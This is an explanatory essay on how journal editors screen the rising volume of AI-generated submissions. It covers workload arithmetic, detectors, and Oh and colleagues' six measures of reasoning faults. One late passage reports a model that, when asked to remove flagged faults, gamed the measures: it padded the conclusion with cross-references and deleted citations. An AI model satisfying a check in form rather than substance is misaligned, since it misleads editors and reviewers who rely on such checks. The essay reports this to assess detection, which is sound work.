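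This approach spares the editor from making an accusation that might be false. But someone still has to judge the quality, and journals are short of that labour. The Chronicle of Higher Education's *AI Is Ruining Scholarship* (2026) reports that editors at recent conferences on applied linguistics and writing studies said their submissions had doubled or tripled in a year. *time for slow philosophy* argues that machine-written papers do harm even if journals reject them all, because they use up time. It also cites figures in which 3.2% of papers with heavy AI use still received a request to revise and resubmit. Authors may therefore gain from submitting more papers, since someone whose chance per paper falls to a third comes out ahead by writing more than three times as many.

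Munger's answer is to reject bad papers quickly. He guesses that sending a paper through review takes about 20 times as long as desk-rejecting it. Suppose a journal gets 100 submissions, desk-rejects 50 and reviews the rest. If a desk rejection counts as one unit of work, the total is 50 + 50 × 20 = 1,050. If submissions triple and the editor still sends out only 50, the total rises by just 19%, to 1,250. If the editor still sends out half, the total triples. The saving therefore depends on whether an editor can recognise the extra bad papers at a glance. That may not always be possible, since the error in the paper by Shah's best-informed author was found only on a close reading.

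Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, argues in *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (Daily Nous, 2026) that when an expert takes the trouble to write up a view, this is evidence that the view deserves attention. Editors therefore have a reason to care, even before reading a paper, whether an expert or a model wrote it. The argument is strongest for an editor with 300 unread papers and much weaker once somebody has read the paper carefully. It also weakens as models get better at the subject.

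A detector's score could therefore help decide which papers an editor examines first, as it did at the interpretability workshop. Reiter (2026) describes a similar approach in *desk rejection is an unfortunate necessity*. Editors check every suspected case by hand, and he calls it bad practice to reject a paper as machine-written only because a detector flagged it.

Munger's criterion of "quality" is still a judgement of prose. An editor who applies it strictly will also reject sound work in awkward English, by authors who could have fixed it with the very tools under suspicion. TMLR's *Acceptance Criteria* are better because they ask whether a paper communicates its findings clearly to its intended readers, which an editor can judge even when the English is plain or clumsy.

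### Can a program do the reading?

Oh and colleagues tried to measure weaknesses in a paper's reasoning automatically. They collected 390 AI-generated papers, some from a system that runs its own experiments and the rest from Agents4Science 2025, a conference for papers by AI agents. They paired each with a human-written paper on the same problem that a leading venue had accepted. Each of their six measures is the share of items in a paper that have a particular fault:

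| Measure | What it counts | Pairs ranked correctly | AI papers caught at a 5% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-references | Sections, tables and figures that no other section mentions | 90.5% | 64.8% |
| Figures | Content in a method diagram that isn't needed to show the method | 80.9% | 36.4% |
| Citations | Works cited without relating them to other work | 79.3% | 44.4% |
| Examples | Papers with a results table but no concrete example | 76.4% | 0% |
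| Repetition | Sentences that largely repeat an earlier section | 72.3% | 46.7% |
| Claims | Key claims in the introduction that nothing leads up to | 58.6% | 15.9% |
| All six combined | | 85.9% | 27.2% |
| Binoculars | | 68.7% | 23.8% |

The combined score ranks 85.9% of pairs correctly, but editors don't receive papers in matched pairs. With a threshold that flags 5% of human papers, the score catches only 27.2% of AI-generated ones, hardly more than Binoculars. Among 1,000 submissions, 200 of them AI-generated, it would flag about 54 AI-generated papers and 40 human ones. Counting cross-references alone works much better than the combined score. Oh and colleagues did not compare their measures with a current commercial detector.

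The human papers had all passed review at strong venues, so the test mixes authorship with quality. For quality screening, the results on ICLR submissions matter more than this flaw. The average probability of AI authorship implied by the combined score fell from 26% for submissions that reviewers rated 2 to 12% for those rated 9. The score also separated rejected from accepted papers better than chance in every year from 2017 to 2025, including the years before ChatGPT, so it evidently picks up faults that reviewers dislike in human work too. But doing better than chance is far from enough to justify rejecting papers automatically.

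The measures may not work well across fields either. Most of the papers come from computer science, and a history article may have no method diagram or results table to examine.

Authors could also game the score. When Oh and colleagues told a model which faults to remove, it dealt with one table that the text never mentioned by filling the conclusion with pointers to three sections, three tables and two figures. It also deleted four citations when it removed a repeated sentence. Their own revision system, which checks each change against the experiment's records, left a gap between AI and human papers 63% smaller than the gap left by the best general revision method. Most of its changes were real improvements, so a journal could welcome them, but they would also make AI-generated papers harder to detect.

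TMLR uses a language model to assess soundness more directly. Since July 2026, every submission has received one AI-generated review, which covers only whether the evidence supports the claims and includes no recommendation. People still write the other reviews, and an editor still decides whether to accept the paper.
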